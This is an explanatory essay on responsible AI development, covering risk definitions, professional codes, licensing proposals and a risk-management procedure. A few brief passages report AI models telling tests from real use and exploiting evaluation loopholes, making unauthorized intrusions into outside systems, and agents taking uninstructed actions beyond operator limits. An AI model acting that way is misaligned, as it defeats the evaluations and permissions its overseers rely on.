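# Responsible AI development as a commitment of the research community

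## What responsible AI development means

Responsible AI development is the practice of building artificial intelligence (AI) so that its risks of harm are tolerable and there is good enough evidence that they are. It includes being willing to delay or drop work when either condition fails. Many AI researchers, and many of their employers, hold that the people who build AI should take on this responsibility through shared norms, without waiting for the law. In this debate, "AI researcher" means anyone who designs, trains, tests or publishes AI methods or models, whether in a university, a company or an open-source project.

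### The definition

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, define a system as responsibly developed if its risks of causing harm are at levels most people would consider tolerable, given how severe the harms would be, and if people would also accept the amount of evidence behind those risk estimates.

Risk depends on how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is. A one-in-a-hundred chance of error may be acceptable in a program that sorts holiday photographs but unacceptable in one that helps run a power grid. Askell and colleagues hold that the risk of irreversible catastrophe must generally be very low, whatever the cause.

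Responsible development requires both that a system be safe to release and that its developers have grounds for judging its safety. The makers of an untested chatbot have failed even if it turns out to be harmless, because they had no grounds for expecting that. A team that carefully measures a serious danger and releases the system anyway has also failed, because it knew the system was dangerous.

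In practice, the definition calls for developers to test safety and security while they are building a system and to evaluate its likely social impact before release. They should also be willing to abandon a research project that cannot meet a high bar of safety, and to hold back a release until they have established that the system "does not pose a risk to consumers or the public". Taken literally, that phrase is stricter than the definition itself. Hardly any useful system poses no risk at all, so tolerable risk is a more workable standard.

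Responsible AI development takes money and staff for testing and careful data collection. It can also reduce sales. A speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but less attractive to buyers, and a company that refuses to build a facial recognition system over civil liberties concerns gives up the revenue. Delay may also lose a company its lead over rivals, which is why Askell and colleagues name five factors that help competitors to hold back together.

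By referring to "most people", Askell and colleagues base the standard on what the public would tolerate, not what developers would. This seems right, but they offer no procedure for finding out what most people would tolerate. Sales figures will not show this, because customers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, and the people it harms are often not customers. For example, when a court buys software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, biased predictions harm the defendants.

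Evidence has become the harder condition to meet. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Some developers now want the evidence earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should exist before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does well. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an organised argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that matching those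 industries' rigour will be difficult. The field agrees that evidence should come first but has not settled how much is enough.

### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

Discussions of AI risk long focused on two categories of harm, accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is harm from a person who uses AI unethically, for instance by making a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic video or recording) to disrupt an election.

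In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse misses a great deal, because both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, meaning harm that arises because a technology changes the situation in which people decide. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, that confidence could fail, and in a crisis even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to escalate early. AI would then have raised the risk of war without any system malfunctioning or anyone misusing one.

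Real cases often fall into more than one category. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was an accident that these incentives had made more likely.

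The type of risk affects what one researcher can do about it. A more careful engineer can prevent an accident, and a laboratory that restricts access can make misuse harder. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that structural risk often stays much the same after any one person acts differently, so the remedy has to be collective.

Bengio and colleagues use a similar set of three risk categories for general-purpose AI: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their systemic category covers effects on jobs and human autonomy, and it lists outcomes more than it explains incentives.

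### Norms, codes, commitments and law

People may mean very different things by "rules" for AI researchers, depending on who writes the rules and what happens to someone who breaks them.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | What happens when someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Community norm | Members of the field, often without putting it on paper | Colleagues disapprove, reviewers object, or the field shuts the person out |
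| Code of ethics | Usually a professional association | The association can reprimand or expel a member |
| Voluntary commitment | The person or organisation making the promise | Reputation suffers; no legal penalty follows |
| Co-regulation | An industry or profession, under government supervision | The government can step in and enforce the rule |
| Regulation | A legislature or public agency | A court or agency can impose a penalty |

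Codes of ethics in computing predate the current wave of AI. The Association for Computing Machinery and the engineers' association IEEE each have one, and doctoral students at SAIL, Stanford University's AI laboratory, recommended both to their colleagues in an opinion piece on researchers' responsibilities. However, expulsion is a weak threat because nobody needs to belong to either body to train a model.

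Self-regulation means that the people or companies bound by a rule also write and enforce it. The best-known example in AI is the company safety framework, a published policy that lists the tests and safeguards a company says it will apply at different levels of model capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They add that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. OpenAI has said it will build shared industry standards with other leading laboratories "with or without government support".

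A company can be subject to several kinds of rules at once. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The California act is ordinary regulation. The European code is closer to co-regulation, because independent experts drafted it with companies taking part, and companies can sign it as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also contains practices that go beyond what the law requires. Regulators can enforce only the legally required practices, so OpenAI would answer only to its critics if it dropped the others.

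Responsible AI Licenses, which the SAIL students describe, let a developer forbid harmful uses of software in its licence terms. The developer sets these terms privately, as with a voluntary commitment, but a user who breaks them may be taken to court.

### Who controls which decision

Responsible development takes many decisions, and hardly anyone in AI research controls all of them.

Doctoral students have a say in their research topic, their data, what goes in the paper and whether to post the code. Most of what the SAIL students recommend is within a student's power: learning the ethical problems of one's own subfield, adding a section on ethical considerations to papers, documenting what a dataset is for and where it may be biased, and raising concerns in teaching and talks. They cite a 2017 paper, co-authored by Margaret Mitchell of Google, on predicting suicide risk from patients'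 writing. The paper warned that others could abuse the research to single people out, and its authors anonymised the data. Students can also ask people to apply for access to a dataset. The maintainers of ImageNet, an image collection central to computer vision, do this before giving easy download access. But a student usually needs a supervisor's agreement to abandon a project, and has no control over what a company later builds from a published method.

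Researchers in companies are much closer to the product. They design the tests, choose which results to show managers, and set many of the technical safeguards. The Uber engineers controlled the brake, but the pressure to show progress came from above them. Executives normally decide whether to release a product, delay a launch, or abandon a product line, so the researchers' role in these decisions is to supply honest evidence and to object when others ignore it.

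An open-source maintainer, who looks after publicly shared code, often has more authority than either. The maintainer may decide what goes into the project, what the default settings are, which warnings the documentation includes and when to release. The maintainer loses much of that authority at release. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public), and the maintainer cannot recall the copies, so nearly all useful precautions have to come before release.

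### How the idea entered the field

Around 2015, machine learning was moving quickly from research papers into products such as speech recognition and photo search, where mistakes could affect the public as well as spoil experiments. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described AI accidents as technical problems for machine learning researchers to solve. The following year, attendees at a conference on beneficial AI drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, an early statement of what researchers should aim for.

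Joy Buolamwini tested leading facial recognition algorithms on herself in 2017 and went on to show that they performed very poorly on people of colour. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) showed that Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, could wrongly match members of the US Congress with people in police photographs. According to the SAIL students, Amazon's documentation had no warning about changing the default settings for police work until the ACLU pointed out the problem. Microsoft asked for regulation of the technology. Askell and colleagues explain that a company might want regulation because, without legal liability or a rule against misuse, safeguards may cost more to build than the company gains from them.

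Researchers also began to make demands of their employers and of each other. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that analyses drone video, and Google soon announced that it would not continue the work. A group of 46 academics and other researchers proposed that scientists publishing new work should explain how it could harm society as well as benefit it. The SAIL students backed the proposal and complained that nobody had explicitly taught or encouraged them to discuss such matters openly. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, started asking authors for a statement of their work's broader impact.

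Responsible development is a pressing matter in late 2026 because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do part of the research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, although they fail 75% of complex coding tasks of one type and the company still calls humans central. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) lists unauthorized intrusions into outside systems by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Industry critics blame many of these events on the companies'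 security lapses. People chose the tasks, permissions and safeguards in those tests, and they remain responsible for the work they hand to an agent.

What does the commitment to responsible development require of researchers who accept it, from first planning a project to deciding to speak up about a danger? Is the commitment enough when competitors may decline to accept it and no law compels them to?

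## Why researchers are said to have a duty, and whether AI is a profession

Some people argue that AI researchers have a special duty because they can foresee harms that others cannot, can still change the design, and benefit from public trust and money. It is not obvious that researchers should carry such a duty, since companies sell AI systems, customers use them, and governments can regulate them.

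### Foresight, control and public trust

The argument that scientists have a duty because they can foresee harm is old. In *On Genies and Bottles* (2009), writing about smallpox and weapons research, the philosopher David Koepsell asks why scientists should escape blame when they are "in the best position to reveal new and deadly aspects of nature". *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, applies the idea to AI, arguing that researchers are close enough to the technology to point out new risks, develop technical solutions and choose employers that share their values.

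Researchers seem to have no special insight into the broad kinds of harm AI could cause. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers collected in the summer of 2024 from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers. When asked how AI could harm people's lives, they most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime, which were also the top three in a survey of the British public. Researchers do know the particulars, such as which dataset is skewed, which test the team skipped, and which safeguard a user could easily remove. That knowledge supports a duty to look for problems and report them, but it does not make researchers good forecasters of what AI will do to society.

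The argument from control relies on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are clear, it has become hard to change. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) note in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* that developers work at the early stage, when changes are easiest. However, developers often need a manager's permission to make these changes.

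Societies trust professions to run their own affairs and expect them to serve the public in return. This expectation is stronger for university researchers, who receive public money, than for company staff, and O'Donovan's team describe AI research as rapidly becoming privatised. But company researchers work closer to the product, so the arguments from foresight and control apply more strongly to them. The duty therefore seems to vary with what a person knows and can change.

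### Neutral knowledge and shared responsibility

Many scientists have replied that knowledge is neutral and that its users are responsible for what they do with it. When a magazine filed cruise missiles under science, the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin objected that misuse was the realm of "politicians, engineers and technologists".

The philosopher Thomas Douglas tests this view by comparing scientific knowledge with ordinary products. A company that makes household cleaning agents should consider whether a buyer wants them for making illegal drugs, even though the company does not intend that use. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) finds no good reason to exempt scientific knowledge, which is also a tool with good and bad uses. Knowledge may be valuable in itself, but its uses would be irrelevant only if that value outweighed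 everything else, in which case governments should fund healthcare only as far as it helps science. Uncertainty about future uses does not excuse researchers from considering them, because they can use rough rules of thumb or ask a specialist agency to assess which uses are likely.

The neutrality defence is even weaker in AI. A physicist's equation may take decades to lead to a weapon, but an AI researcher often publishes code or a trained model that someone can run the same day.

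Douglas takes more seriously a different defence, that moral work can be divided. Lawyers argue for their clients and leave it to the legal system to produce just verdicts. Scientists might likewise pursue knowledge and leave regulators to judge its uses. This works only if regulators do their part, and Douglas observes that research ethics committees generally look at how a study is carried out, not at how others might misuse its results. Researchers therefore cannot assume that someone else has assessed the risk of misuse. Better regulation would lighten the individual researcher's duty.

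A further objection is that responsibility is spread over too many people. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which software engineers saw the ethical consequences of their work as many steps away from their own stage in the AI supply chain. Engineers who noticed problems often lacked the power to fix them.

Lack of power is a real excuse, but being one of many contributors is not an excuse by itself. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of lecture notes, discusses the "principle of divisibility" proposed by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. Roughly, if it takes a hundred similar acts to cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it. Douglas adds that people may have reason to stay out of a group that does wrong even when their own contribution is insignificant, as many people believe about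 their carbon footprint. The shares in an AI project are also unequal, since the person who runs the safety tests has a larger one than the person who formats the training data.

### Would someone else do it anyway?

The most common excuse is that refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the work. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, a Polish translation of an English paper, Glover (2003) discusses a scientist who gives this reason for developing chemical and biological weapons. Computer science students also gave this excuse when Abdalla's team asked them about applying to companies whose conduct worried them.

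The reasoning behind the excuse is called replaceability. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applied it to careers, defining the effect of taking a job as the difference between what you would do in it and what the next candidate would do. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), gives the example of a surgeon who saves 100 lives but whose true impact is smaller, because someone else would probably have taken the post. The article also warns against using this reasoning to ignore the direct harm a job does. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, accepts that people should compare their choices with what would otherwise happen, but calls the replaceability consideration itself "highly suspect".

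A hypothetical example shows when refusing matters. Suppose a researcher could finish a hacking tool in month 12. Once released, the tool would do 10 units of harm a month until month 24, when defenders would have fixed the weakness it exploits.

| The researcher's choice | When the tool appears | Months of harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work | Month 12 | 12 | 120 |
| Refuses; a replacement finishes three months later | Month 15 | 9 | 90 |
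| Refuses; a replacement finishes a year later | Month 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses; nobody takes over | Never | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that nobody takes over, and *d* the delay in months if somebody does, up to a maximum of 12. The expected harm that a refusal prevents is then

120*p* + 10*d*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 10% and *d* is three months, refusing prevents 12 + 27 = 39 units, about a third of the total. Delay accounts for 27 of those units, more than two-thirds, so it is a mistake to dismiss a refusal because it only delays the work.

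Delay helps in this example because the defenders are already at work. If they began only when the tool appeared and then needed 12 months, the tool would do 120 units of harm no matter when it came out. A refusal would then prevent only the 12 units that come from the chance that nobody takes over. The value of a delay therefore depends on what other people do with the time.

Douglas argues that delays of months or years could be long enough to develop new regulations or defences, and researchers have kept to a delay of that length. In January 2012, after two groups had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible by air between ferrets, researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. Douglas also points out that discoveries build on each other, so a short delay in one area may hold up others.

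Replaceability can also count against refusing. Suppose the researcher could stay and add access controls that halve the harm to 60 units, while a replacement would leave them out and finish three months later, causing 90 units. Refusing is then better only if the chance that nobody takes over is above one in three. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre criticises MacAskill for arguing similarly that an altruistic person might take a harmful job because the alternative candidate would do less good with the salary. Self-deception is a danger here because anyone who wants the job has a motive to overestimate their influence, and the access controls are no protection if a manager can remove them.

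The chance that nobody takes over the work depends on what the rest of the field will accept. If nine other people could do it and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all nine refuse is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. If a norm against such work lowers each person's chance of agreeing to 20%, the chance that all nine refuse rises to 0.8⁹, or about 13%. In practice, refusals are not independent. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) includes Glover's point about spirals, in which an act that seems to make no difference does make one by influencing what others do next.

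People may also misjudge how willing others are. Abdalla's team surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. On average, they ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six job considerations. Even so, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, while only 1% thought the field as a whole felt that way. For companies that damage mental health, the figures were 23% and 6%. The sample was small, and volunteers may differ from other students. But if the pattern is general, students underestimate how many of their colleagues share their doubts, and so find "someone else will do it" more convincing than they should.

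### The ACM Code of Ethics

The best-known statement of these duties in computing is the Association for Computing Machinery's Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct. The current version (ACM, 2018) replaced one from 1992 and makes the public good the paramount consideration.

Clause 2.5 matters most for AI. Under it, computing professionals should evaluate systems thoroughly, including their possible risks, and take "extraordinary care" over machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, or not deploy it. They must report anything that might lead to major risk. Machine learning warrants special treatment because developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so reading the code will not reveal how a system might fail. In a later statement, ACM (2022) added that AI developers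 should carry out extensive impact assessments before deployment.

Clause 2.5 is hard to reconcile with some open-weight releases, since reassessing a model achieves little once its copies cannot be recalled. Read strictly, the clause would require developers to withhold the weights of any model whose risks they cannot reliably predict, a requirement many open-source developers would reject.

Several other clauses bear on risk:

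- Clause 1.2, on avoiding harm, obliges professionals to undo or reduce harm they did not intend, and to report signs of danger. If leaders do not act, it may be necessary to blow the whistle, but only after careful assessment, since careless reports can do harm too.
- Clause 1.3 calls for full disclosure of a system's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties.
- Clause 1.7 protects confidential information, with an exception for evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the Code. Professionals should disclose such evidence only to appropriate authorities.
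- Clause 2.3 covers employers' policies as well as laws. Professionals must follow them unless there is a compelling ethical justification not to. They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels first, and accept responsibility if they break it.
- Clause 2.6 makes a professional's own ethical judgement the final guide to whether to take on an assignment.
- Clause 2.9, on security, allows that when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to implement the system.
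- Clauses 3.1 and 3.7 are aimed especially at leaders. They should consider the public good at every stage, from research to disposal, and keep watching how society uses systems that have become part of its infrastructure. If standards of care do not exist, they have a duty to see that someone develops them.

Clause 4.2 asks members to consider reporting violations to ACM, which can take remedial action.

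Together, the clauses support most of what advocates of responsible AI development want, including the willingness to abandon a project. They give much less guidance on how much testing is enough or how likely a harm must be before a team should stop. The drafters acknowledge that the Code is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems. In *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020), Gogoll and colleagues go further and argue that codes give developers hardly any direction. They propose that development teams deliberate about the ethics of their own projects instead.

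### Does reading the code change decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM Code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

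Everyone then read 11 short scenarios on matters such as user data, code quality and the responsibility to report problems. For each, they picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. Most of the scenarios came from questions developers had posted online or from an earlier study of business students.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. That remained true when the researchers counted only the students in the code group who had opened the full text or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page. One scenario resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen cars ran software that reduced emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code chose to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

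Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the software, and the other students were significantly more willing. The comparison was not randomised, so students who follow the news may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the result suggests that teachers might do better with cases than with principles.

The experiment measured only what people said they would do, gave them only two actions to choose from, and could have missed a small effect. The comparison group had also been told that the company valued strong ethical standards, so the result shows that adding the ACM text to a general ethical reminder had no detectable effect, but not that codes are useless. In other fields, several studies have found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, while others have found no effect.

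Defenders of the Code have broader aims for it than changing a decision within minutes. An article in Communications of the ACM reports that the 1992 version helped teach students, guide practitioners, address legal issues and give the public a standard for judging professionals. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, told Xconomy (*New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*) that the long-term aim was to make attention to social impact routine. A one-off experiment cannot rule out such a long-term effect, but it is not evidence of one either. Murphy-Hill, one of the experimenters, told NC State (2018) that keeping the Code up to date was "admirable" and that the question now was what else the profession could do.

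### Is AI work a profession?

One answer is to put institutions behind the code, as medicine does. The table compares the three fields, using the United States for engineering.

| Mark of a profession | Medicine | Engineering | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry requirements | A medical degree and supervised training | For a licence, usually an accredited degree, exams and several years' experience | None beyond what each employer or university sets |
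| Licence | Required to practise | Required to offer services to the public; many engineers in industry work without one | None |
| Disciplinary body | Medical boards can take away a licence | State boards can take away a licence | ACM can expel members, who can carry on working |
| Duties above the employer's orders | Doctors can cite their code when they refuse, and their replacements would have to follow it too | Licensed engineers must put public safety first and can refuse to sign off plans | ACM members should put the public good first, but an employer can replace them |

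AI research nominally has the last of these marks and lacks the others. Strümke and colleagues think this is why so many ethical guidelines have achieved so little. They describe the developer's position as a social dilemma, in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals have too much to lose by doing so. In their example, developers discover that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. They tell management, which is indifferent and threatens to replace them. Society wants an ethical product, the company wants profit, and the developers want an ethical product but usually put keeping their jobs first. Adding ethicists to the team would not help, because the company employs them too.

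Strümke and colleagues propose a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems. National organisations would keep registers of developers and maintain a professional code, and a developer who broke it could lose the licence. A company could no longer get round a refusal by hiring someone else, because the next licensed developer would be bound by the same code. This change would make a refusal effective in the arithmetic above. Strümke and colleagues also expect the benefits to extend from developers to companies, since companies that cannot find people to do unethical work cannot compete by doing it.

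Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, also wants AI to learn from older fields. In *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), he compares AI science to a "late-stage teenager" with new powers and poor judgement. Biomedical researchers, by contrast, agreed not to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human eggs, sperm or embryos, and when one scientist did so anyway, others shut him out of meetings and journals. Reich doubts that anyone can name an AI scientist who was treated the same way for building a harmful model. He thinks a company's own code achieves little if bad practices continue elsewhere. He calls for leading scientists to speak up for shared norms, for review boards like those that oversee research on human subjects, and for outside auditors. The CRISPR case supports this combination better than it supports norms alone, because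 the Chinese government also sent the scientist to prison.

The first objection to licensing is that it is unclear who would need a licence. AI projects involve statisticians, doctors, linguists and self-taught programmers, some of whom already belong to another profession. Strümke and colleagues admit this difficulty, and also admit that rival associations might publish conflicting codes or that large technology companies might influence the content of those codes. They reply that these conditions have to change, but do not explain in much detail how.

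Geography is a bigger problem, because a surgeon has to be where the patient is, but a company can hire AI developers in a country that requires no licence, and anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it. A licence might also keep out students and small open-source projects while doing little to restrain large companies, which could easily pay for the training. Exams also work best when a field agrees on what a competent person should know. In 1999 ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. American engineering boards later introduced a licensing exam in software engineering, but dropped it in 2019 because few people took it.

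These objections are strong against licensing every developer but weaker against a narrower rule, modelled on engineering, requiring a licensed person to sign off each high-risk system before release. Students and hobbyists could carry on as before, and a company could not simply overrule a licensed person who refused to sign. The rule would also suit teams in which AI agents do much of the work, since a human would still be responsible for the result. Nobody has tested such a rule in AI, and Strümke and colleagues concede that professional codes might have less effect than they hope. Either kind of licence would need a law to make it compulsory, so it would be co-regulation, not a norm that researchers could establish by themselves.

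## How a research team manages risk, step by step

The ACM Code obliges computing professionals to evaluate risks thoroughly but gives them little guidance on how to do it. Standards bodies have turned this duty into a procedure. A team works out what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it makes changes. It then records what it did and continues to monitor the risks.

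Two documents set out this procedure for AI. ISO/IEC 23894, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023, applies ISO's general risk-management approach to AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Both are voluntary and let each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate.

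### The risk management cycle

The steps in this table come from ISO, and the last column gives the nearest NIST function. "Govern" is missing from that column because it applies to the whole cycle. Govern covers who is responsible for what, who needs training, and which executives are accountable for the result.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who usually decides | NIST function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
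| Identify | The design, likely users, past incidents, outsiders' views | A list of possible harms | The research team | Map |
| Analyse | The list and test results | An estimate of how likely and how severe each harm is | The people who run the tests | Map and measure |
| Evaluate | The estimates and a limit on acceptable risk | A decision to go ahead, reduce the risk or stop | The head of the group, or an executive | Measure and manage |
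| Treat | The risks over the limit | Safeguards, and an estimate of the risk that remains | The project leader, with approval from above | Manage |
| Record | The results of every other step | A risk register and public documentation | A named person on the team | All four |
| Monitor | Incident reports, user complaints, new research | A fresh assessment, or an order to stop | Someone with the power to halt the work | Measure and manage |

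Suppose a university group has trained a model that finds flaws in software. (The group and all its figures are invented.) Programmers could use the model to fix their own code, and criminals could use it to break into other people's systems.

The group begins by identifying harms. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists what teams should achieve, the suggested sources include past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a formula that also helps:

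Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

The multiplication signs only mean that the three interact. Here, the hazard is the severity of the flaws the model can find, exposure is the number of computers running the affected software, and vulnerability is how slowly their owners install fixes. A team can look for a different safeguard to reduce each one. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against searching for a single root cause, because deadline pressure or a weak safety culture can contribute to an accident without directly triggering it.

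NIST expects the team to make a first decision at this point about whether to build the system. Ideally the team decides before training, when the project is easiest to drop.

In the analysis step, the group estimates the risks on its list. It might run its model on programs with known flaws and count how many the model finds, then compare how far novices get in exploiting those flaws with and without the model's help. NIST wants teams to start with the most significant risks, test under conditions close to real use, and document any risk they cannot measure. Standard tests will not suit every project, and in August 2026 NIST released a draft four-stage method for teams to build their own, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

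The group then compares its estimates with a limit. It should set the limit before it sees any results, because afterwards people can easily choose one they have already met. Large AI companies write such limits into their safety frameworks as capability thresholds. A university group often has nothing similar, and the person who decides may also be the one who most wants the paper published.

If a risk is over the limit, the team can drop the work, change the model, restrict access, or warn software makers about the flaws before publishing. Hendrycks and Mazeika list design principles from other safety-critical industries, such as layering several defences and giving a system only the permissions it needs. Before deployment, NIST wants a team to show that the residual risk, which is the risk left after treatment, is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely.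 When estimating residual risk, the team should give little weight to safeguards that a user can easily remove.

A research team usually keeps its internal record of risks in a risk register, a table in which each row lists a risk, its estimated size, the safeguards and the person responsible. A small group's register might fit on a single page. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, explains how the registers of separate teams can feed into one risk profile for senior leaders.

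Monitoring now has to start during training, because AI agents can cause trouble before release. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The agencies recommend testing the monitors themselves, and checking and strengthening containment before restarting the agent.

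The cycle is less orderly in practice than in a table. NIST says its actions are not a checklist and that teams may take the functions in any order once governance is in place, though it expects most to begin with mapping. Version 1.0 of the framework, from January 2023, is still current, but NIST is revising it, according to the project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A group that took its list of harms only from the revised text might therefore leave out disinformation, the top worry in the survey by O'Donovan's team.

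### Open weights or vetted access?

The hypothetical group is choosing between publishing its model's weights and giving access only to vetted security professionals. It considers one harm, a wave of break-ins costing $50 million. Publishing the weights would reach more defenders and so bring a larger benefit. Expected harm is the chance of the harm multiplied by its cost.

| Situation | Option | Added chance of harm | Expected harm | Benefit | Net value |
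|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No similar tool exists | Open weights | 4% | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| No similar tool exists | Vetted access | 1% | $0.5 million | $1.2 million | +$0.7 million |
| Similar tools are public | Open weights | 1% | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | +$1.0 million |
| Similar tools are public | Vetted access | 0.5% | $0.25 million | $1.2 million | +$0.95 million |

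If no similar tool exists, vetted access is clearly better than open release, which is worse than publishing nothing. Vetted access still leaves a 1% residual risk, since a vetted user could leak or misuse the model.

If similar tools are already public, some break-ins will happen whatever the group does. The group should count only the chance of a break-in that its own release adds, which is the marginal risk. Open weights then become the better option by $50,000.

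Open weights bring $0.3 million more benefit than vetted access. That is 0.6% of $50 million, so open weights are the better option whenever they add less than 0.6 percentage points more risk than vetted access does. The gap in risk is three points in the first situation and half a point in the second. No test of a new model is likely to be precise enough to distinguish a gap of 0.5 points from one of 0.7.

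In the second situation, a team can easily make the mistake of subtracting what is already public from the harm but not from the benefit. It will then tend to favour release. If attackers already have similar tools, so do defenders, and the benefit of the release should shrink too. If the benefits of both options halve, open weights are worth $0.25 million and vetted access $0.35 million, so vetted access is again the better choice.

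Marginal risk also has a weakness when a whole field uses it as a rule. If ten groups each release a tool that independently adds a 1% chance of the same harm, the combined chance is about 10%, although each group can truthfully say it added little. Each release also makes the next one look safer by comparison.

Uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using a model, is difficult to measure, and official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft on the subject on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use for advanced AI.

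### Rare and extreme harms

Now suppose the group adds to its list a 0.1% chance that open weights lead to an attack on essential services costing $5 billion. The expected harm from such an attack is $5 million, more than three times the benefit of open release. This lowers the net value of open weights from $1 million to minus $4 million.

That result depends almost entirely on the chance of a disaster, which nobody can check. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected harm is only $0.5 million and open release still looks worthwhile. Above 0.02%, or one chance in 5,000, the expected harm exceeds the benefit. Even 3,000 similar releases without a disaster would only just support the claim that the chance is below 0.1%, and no such record exists for a new kind of model.

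The ranking of the options is less sensitive to the estimates than the totals are. If vetting makes the attack ten times less likely, vetted access is better than open weights in the second situation unless the chance of an attack under open release is below about one in 90,000. The group can therefore conclude that vetting is worthwhile even if it has no idea whether that chance is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

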